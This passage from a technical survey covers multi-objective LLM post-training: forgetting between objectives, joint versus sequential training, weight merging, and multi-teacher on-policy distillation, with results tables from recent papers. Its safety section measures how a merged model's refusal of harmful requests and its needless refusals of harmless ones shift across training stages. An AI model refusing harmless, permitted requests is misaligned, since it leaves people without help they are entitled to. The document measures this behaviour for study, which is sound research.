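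Some of OGPSA's gains are also larger than its theory predicts. Under plain gradient descent, removing part of the safety gradient cannot make the safety loss fall faster, to first order, yet several safety scores rose. Projection also should not raise an ability above its starting point, but Llama's SimpleQA score rose from 1.9% to 3.3%. Sun and colleagues leave measurements of gradient conflict to future work, so it is unclear how much of each update the projection removed.

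The projection may have removed very little. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another. During the second stage, the average cosine between the two objectives' gradients stayed between −0.007 and 0.028 for all four pairs of objectives, in both orders. Projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.028 would shorten an update by only 0.04%. These components could still add up if they pointed the same way at every step, and batch noise can hide a larger conflict.

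Whether a model forgot the first objective depended on the objectives and their order. The table shows the share of the first objective's preference pairs on which the model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model did. A share of 50% means no overall change.

| First objective, then second | After first stage, % | After second stage, % |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1 | 55.4 |
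| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |

On HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness each declined when the other was trained second. On PKU-SafeRLHF, only helpfulness declined, so knowing which two goals are being trained isn't enough to predict which will suffer. Harmlessness had a much stronger training signal in PKU-SafeRLHF, which may have made it less likely to decline. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that existing studies of the alignment tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

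### Joint and sequential training

Another way to prevent forgetting is to train on both objectives at once rather than in sequence. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some datasets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning stays a fixed distance from the best weighted sum of the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The two-parameter example shows how this can happen, since longer training on the new task would never bring $x$ back to zero.

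Computing both losses at every step takes more time and memory, so Fernando and colleagues propose ALRIGHT, which takes a DPO step with probability $\lambda$ and a supervised step otherwise. Its average gradient equals that of the weighted sum. MAXRIGHT instead trains whichever objective is further from its own best value, after weighting, as Tchebycheff scalarization does.

They trained Llama-3-8B on human preferences and on general instructions, using the same datasets for every method. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred to the preference dataset's responses, for three divisions of the training.

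| Method | One quarter DPO | Half DPO | Three quarters DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Weighted sum at every step | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

ALRIGHT is most fairly compared with sequential training, because the two use about the same amount of computation, while training on the full weighted sum took up to 58% longer. ALRIGHT's win rate was 20 to 31 points higher than sequential training's. Their MMLU scores differed by less than three points, and neither method scored higher every time. If the sequential runs ended with supervised fine-tuning, as in the theorem, the win rate mostly measures the objective they trained first, and reversing the order might have narrowed the gap.

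Another way to save computation is to give instruction data and preference data the same format. Wang and colleagues describe UFT, which assigns the maximum reward to every instruction example so one loss can cover both.

Training in stages sometimes works better than joint training. In the mathematics experiments in *Decouple before Integration*, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did better than adding the two losses. Both stages taught the same skill, so the second was unlikely to erase what the first had taught. Joint training helps more when the second stage would not reveal such damage, as when a model learns to refuse harmful requests and then trains only on harmless instructions.

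## Training objectives separately and merging the results

Instead of training jointly on every objective in one run, many developers now train a separate copy of the model, a *specialist*, on each objective or domain and then combine the copies into one model. Each specialist can have its own rewards, KL coefficient and stopping point. One specialist's objective can't interfere with another's while they are being trained, so any interference between them appears when the developers combine them.

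### Averaging parameters

The cheapest way to combine specialists is to average their parameters, which researchers usually call *weight averaging*. Write $\theta_0$ for the checkpoint from which all the specialists started, $\phi_i$ for the parameters of specialist $i$, and $\tau_i=\phi_i-\theta_0$ for the change that training made. The merged model is

$$\theta_0+\sum_i\alpha_i\tau_i.$$

Plain averaging of $K$ specialists sets every $\alpha_i$ to $1/K$, so with five specialists each contributes a fifth of its change. *Task arithmetic* uses other coefficients, which don't have to add up to 1. *TIES* also drops the smallest changes. When the specialists' changes to a parameter go in opposite directions, it keeps only those in the dominant direction.

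A model with averaged parameters may not behave like an average of the original models. In the earlier two-token model, the only parameter $p$ is the probability of writing $a$. If one specialist always writes $aa$ ($p=1$) and the other always writes $bb$ ($p=0$), choosing between them at random earns an average of 0.5 on each reward. Averaging their parameters gives $p=0.5$, which earns only 0.25 on each because the merged model writes $ab$ or $ba$ half the time, neither of which earns a reward.

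The damage from averaging depends on how the specialists were trained. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on five tasks, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO, then merged the specialists in pairs. The table gives each specialist's score before merging and its average score after it was merged with the others using TIES.

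| Task | Supervised, before | Supervised, merged | GRPO, before | GRPO, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

The GRPO specialists lost 7.1% of their average score when merged. Ren and colleagues report a 19% loss for the supervised specialists, based on an average of 61.5 before merging. The five scores actually average 65.1, which makes the loss 23%. The gap was smaller with plain averaging, where the GRPO specialists lost 17% and the supervised ones lost 26%, again using the corrected average. Most of the GRPO loss under plain averaging came from the puzzles, where the score fell by more than half. Specialists trained with two other reinforcement learning algorithms also merged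 better than supervised ones, as did specialists built from two other base models.

One reason is that reinforcement learning changes the parameters less. On mathematics, the change had a length of 0.78 under reinforcement learning and 6.5 under supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers gave a length of 2.36, so training on text the model would already write accounts for much of the difference.

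Ren and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning produces changes that conflict less than those from supervised training. They moved each specialist toward the merged model and, in a separate test, the same distance in a random direction. The random moves did little harm. Moving toward the merged model hurt the supervised specialists but not the GRPO ones. However, the GRPO specialists had a much shorter distance to move, so this does not show that their changes point in less harmful directions. Scaling the GRPO changes up to the length of the supervised ones before merging would test whether direction matters apart from distance.

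Their third argument is that reinforcement learning updates shrink as training converges, because the average size of an advantage cannot exceed the standard deviation of the reward. With a reward of 0 or 1, that limit is 0.5 when half the responses succeed and 0.1 when 99% do. But the limit approaches zero only if the model comes to succeed, or fail, almost every time. If its success rate on a prompt settles at 50%, the updates need not shrink.

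### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Parameter averaging needs no further training. *Multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, or MOPD, does need it, and uses the specialists as teachers for a single student model. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. A router picks the specialist responsible for that kind of prompt.
3. The specialist reads the student's response and computes, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token.
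4. An update moves the student's probabilities at those positions toward the specialist's.

KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, writes the loss as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the teacher for prompt $x$ and $w_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. The loss contains no reward. It is a KL penalty with a teacher in place of the reference model and nothing to oppose it.

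Suppose a student model responds to a harmful request by starting with "Sorry" with probability 0.2 and "Sure" with probability 0.8, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence at that position is 1.36, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Reflection AI computes this divergence over the whole vocabulary, which avoids the vanishing gradient caused by putting the K1 estimate in the loss.

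Training a student model on its own responses matters because training it only on its teachers' responses gives it no training in recovering from its own mistakes. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) compared the two approaches using models that handle both images and text. Both runs started from the same parameter-averaged model, which scored 67.6, and used the same 25,600 prompts, teachers and loss. After 50 updates, the model trained on the student's responses scored 69.8 and the one trained on the teachers' responses scored 68.6.

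Supervised fine-tuning on teachers' text can transfer more of the new skill than MOPD when the teachers are much larger than the student, but it also lowers scores more outside the training domains. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned agent tasks from teachers with 8 billion. Fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' performance and MOPD recovered 73.3%, but scores outside the training domains fell by 14.8 points with fine-tuning and 3.3 with MOPD. When the teachers were the same size as the student, both methods recovered more than 96%, and fine-tuning still lowered scores more outside those domains (5.4 points against 2.1).

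### Distillation is still a weighted sum

The MOPD loss has one term per teacher, and all the terms act on the same parameters. These terms are easier to add than rewards because they all measure KL divergence per token, so none can dominate just because someone gave it a larger scale. Most prompts also have only one teacher, so two terms rarely apply to the same response. If one network can match each teacher on that teacher's prompts, every term can reach zero at once.

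The terms still have weights, even if nobody sets them. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Branch and Consolidate* that averaging the loss over all tokens gives more influence to teachers whose prompts call for long responses. In their data, general reasoning responses averaged 5,500 tokens and perception responses 1,100, so with equal numbers of prompts the reasoning teacher would count five times as much. To avoid this, they average within each response, then over each teacher's prompts, then over teachers. Reflection AI averages over all tokens, so one coding session of 10,000 tokens would count as much as 50 refusals of 200 tokens each.

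Reflection AI built its model Beam from two teachers: an agentic specialist, trained on coding, reasoning and tool use, and an alignment specialist, trained on helpfulness, safety and conversation. For instruction-following prompts and questions about long documents, the router picks each teacher with probability 0.5. If the teachers assign probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ to a token, the loss is lowest when the student's probability for that token is proportional to $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$. The closed form for summed rewards multiplies factors in the same way. Either teacher can therefore nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. If one teacher gives two possible tokens 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.001 and 0.999, the student's best probability for the first is 0.03, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.25.

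### When specialists have moved far apart

MOPD works best when the teachers are still close to the student. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained five specialists and a student from the same four-billion-parameter checkpoint. MOPD recovered 96% of the finance specialist's gain and 93% of the instruction-following specialist's, both trained by reinforcement learning. For the three specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning, it recovered 25% of the gain in law, 4% in tool use and none in medicine. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding, though the specialists differed in subject as well as training method.

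Starting from an average of the specialists raised mean recovery from 42.8% to 53.8%. Kim and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Every 25 updates, they tested the student in each domain, and wherever it had regained at most 60% of the specialist's gain, they added 0.3 times that specialist's parameter change. Mean recovery rose to 86.9%. It was 79.0% when they added the same total amounts before distillation, so the merged model depends on the order of the steps as well as the coefficients.

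Liang and colleagues studied six specialists trained with large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the specialists' average gain each method recovered and its score on multi-step business tasks, which had their own specialist.

| Model | Gain recovered, % | Business agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 0 | 72.9 |
| Parameter averaging | 24.1 | 71.9 |
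| TIES | 42.3 | 72.2 |
| Plain MOPD | 30.0 | 69.3 |
| Full recipe | 97.0 | 74.3 |
| Specialists | 100 | 74.6 |

Plain MOPD made the model worse at the agent tasks, even though the specialist for those tasks was among the teachers. Too little weight is an unlikely cause, because plain MOPD averages over tokens, which gives longer responses more weight, and the agent tasks had some of the longest. The specialists gained only 3.6 points on average, so the gap between TIES and plain MOPD is less than half a point, but the agent score fell by 3.6 points under plain MOPD.

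The full recipe starts from an average of the student and specialists. It trains on prompts that a specialist solves and the original student does not, and gives every teacher equal weight. To preserve what the student could already do, it also uses a frozen copy of the averaged model as a teacher on prompts the original student could answer. Ten further updates, aimed at the skills that lagged most, raised recovery from 91.3% to 97.0%.

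### Why model developers use specialists

KwaiKAT trained five specialists, including ones for software engineering, tool use and web development. Its report justifies using MOPD by citing a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse. It attributes this effect to parameter averaging, task arithmetic and supervised fine-tuning on one domain at a time, but makes no such claim about reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains. The report compares the finished model with other companies' models, not with versions merged in other ways, so it does not show how much MOPD helped. Liang and colleagues' table also shows see-saw effects, but the largest occurred with plain MOPD.

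KwaiKAT also found that distillation became unstable on long tasks. As a student's response grows, it can drift into situations that were absent from the teacher's training, where the teacher's probabilities become unreliable. KwaiKAT therefore first trains the student on text from the specialists. During distillation, it compares the teacher's and student's most likely tokens, lowers $w_t$ where they differ, and ignores the rest of a response if they differ for too long.

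Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model with seven specialists, six trained with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning. The developers grouped 13 kinds of automatic check into the six GRPO runs. They give two reasons for not training one policy on everything. The first is an engineering problem, which is that the checks take very different amounts of time. The second is that the checks' rewards vary by different amounts, so mixing them would let a failure in one domain affect the others. The second reason is plausible, given the earlier finding that some tasks dominate the updates in mixed reinforcement learning, but it is a rationale for the design rather than an experimental result.

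The grouping also limits how much separate training can help alignment. One Motif specialist covers dialogue quality, instruction following and safety together, so any conflict between safety and helpfulness remains within a single training run.

Reflection AI's alignment specialist has the same limitation, and its developers saw interference when they trained it. They included tool-use tasks in which the model had to ask a simulated user for missing details, and afterward the model asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. They fixed this by multiplying the helpfulness reward by penalties for needless content and for withholding an answer.

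Reflection AI says the main benefit of separate specialists is practical, since teams can develop and evaluate each one on its own. Its agentic training run shows little sign that the skills involved needed to be separated. For about a quarter of that run, the model trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming, and its software engineering scores held steady. It then trained only on software engineering, and its other scores did not fall. Its score on a web search benchmark rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the run included any search tasks.

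The merged student kept most of the specialists' skills. It started from supervised training on data for both specialists, including responses the specialists had written. This training was not enough without MOPD. The student scored 40.2 on the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, below the agentic specialist's 43.4, but it beat that specialist on the other five coding benchmarks. On the instruction-following test IFBench, it scored 79.3, above the alignment specialist's 77.3. Reflection AI does not compare this student with a model trained on both sets of rewards at once.

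### Comparisons with mixed reinforcement learning

The natural alternative to training specialists is a single reinforcement learning run on a mixture of all the tasks. Park, Bae and colleagues compared the two on four kinds of puzzle in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026). The specialists had four billion parameters and the student had eight billion. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each student score averaged over five points in training and each specialist score taken from one finished model.

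| Model and training | Knights and Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B specialists | 57.5 | 46.6 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning, one task each | 54.2 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| 8B, mixed reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| 8B, distillation, one task each | 55.0 | 39.6 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
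| 8B, MOPD | 57.1 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
| 8B, OPRD | 80.7 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 55.0 | 58.8 |

Mixed training beat the specialists' average by three points, while MOPD levelled off near that average. This does not show that mixing is better than merging, because the mixed model was twice the size of the specialists. MOPD's loss is lowest when the student copies its teachers, so it does not reward a larger student for surpassing them.

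The rows for models of equal size are more informative. Mixed reinforcement learning did better on all four puzzles than training a separate 8B model on each. The mixed run was twice as long but divided its examples among four tasks, so each task received about half as many examples as in a separate run. These results show no sign of interference, and training on one puzzle may have helped with the others. MOPD did about as well as distilling each specialist into a separate student, so adding the four distillation terms together did not reduce performance on average.

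Park and colleagues' own method, OPRD, keeps the reward in charge. At each token it finds the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher's preferences, written as a vector $d$ of length 1. It then replaces the student's reward gradient $g$ with

$$g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d,$$

normally with $\lambda=0.5$. If $g=(1,0)$ and $d=(0.6,0.8)$, the result is $(1.18,0.24)$. The teacher can speed up or tilt an update that the reward supports, but where $g$ is zero it adds nothing. The student therefore has no separate target to match, and it finished well above the specialists on every puzzle.

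The ranking of mixed training and MOPD can reverse when the specialists and student start from the same model. *MMVistaReason* (2026) trained two image-reasoning specialists, starting from the same supervised model as the student. The table gives averages over the paper's benchmarks, and the range for MOPD covers both directions of the KL divergence.

| Model size | Before | Mixed reinforcement learning | MOPD |
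|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 70.8 | 71.3 | 72.3–72.8 |
| 9 billion | 72.3 | 73.2 | 74.2–74.4 |

At each size, the better version of MOPD matched or beat mixed training on all 15 benchmarks. For a developer whose specialists are as large as the final model, this result is more relevant than Park and colleagues' comparison. But the lead is only one or two points, and MOPD requires training the specialists as well as the student, so a fair test would give mixed training the same total computation as MOPD.

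*Open-MOPD* (2026) studies uneven transfer from three teachers, in mathematics, coding and instruction following. To find where MOPD loses performance, which a comparison with mixed training cannot show, it compares a joint run with distillation from each teacher alone. This applies the single-term test to distillation. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, adding the main idea from *Open-MOPD* to plain MOPD raised recovery from 30.0% to 69.2%.

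### Whether safety survives merging

Almost all of this evidence concerns skills whose answers a program or a judge can grade. Ren and colleagues did not merge a safety specialist, and neither Park and colleagues' puzzles nor the image benchmarks include harmful requests. KwaiKAT's evaluation covers coding and tool use.

Reflection AI does report how safety changed at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised the alignment specialist's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests by 8.3%, relative to the supervised model, and lowered its rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. MOPD then lowered the refusal or redirection rate by 4.4% and raised the answer rate by 9.9%. The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. If each change is relative to the stage before, the supervised model refused or redirected about 86% of harmful requests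 and answered about 83% of harmless ones, while the specialist refused or redirected about 93% and answered about 74%.

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected, % | Harmless requests answered, % |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 86 | 83 |
| Alignment specialist | 93 | 74 |
| Merged model | 89 | 82 |

Merging therefore removed more than half of the gain in refusals and most of the increase in needless refusals. Reflection AI saw the same pattern in earlier versions. A developer might welcome the result, since the average of the two rates is slightly higher after merging than before. The alignment specialist was the only teacher on safety prompts, so a student that had fully learned from it would have kept both changes. The simplest explanation is that the student moved only part of the way from a supervised starting point toward the specialist. Training on the agentic specialist's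 prompts could also have weakened the refusals, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

Refusals may be harder to transfer than skills because they depend on very few tokens. Suppose the teacher begins a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the student does so with probability 0.02. The KL divergence at the first token is 0.086. If the student then writes a 200-token refusal that otherwise matches the teacher's, the average per token is only 0.0004. The loss would be close to zero while the student still complied with one harmful request in 50. Harmful responses would produce a larger loss, but only when the student sampled them.

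A merged model could also behave like one specialist or the other depending on how a prompt looks. Reflection AI calls this "split-braining" and tested for it by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. Reasoning did not degrade, but models sometimes did not respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment specialist's behaviour. A more important test for safety would place harmful requests inside prompts that look like ordinary coding or tool-use tasks, and compare the merged model's refusals with the alignment specialist's on the same prompts.
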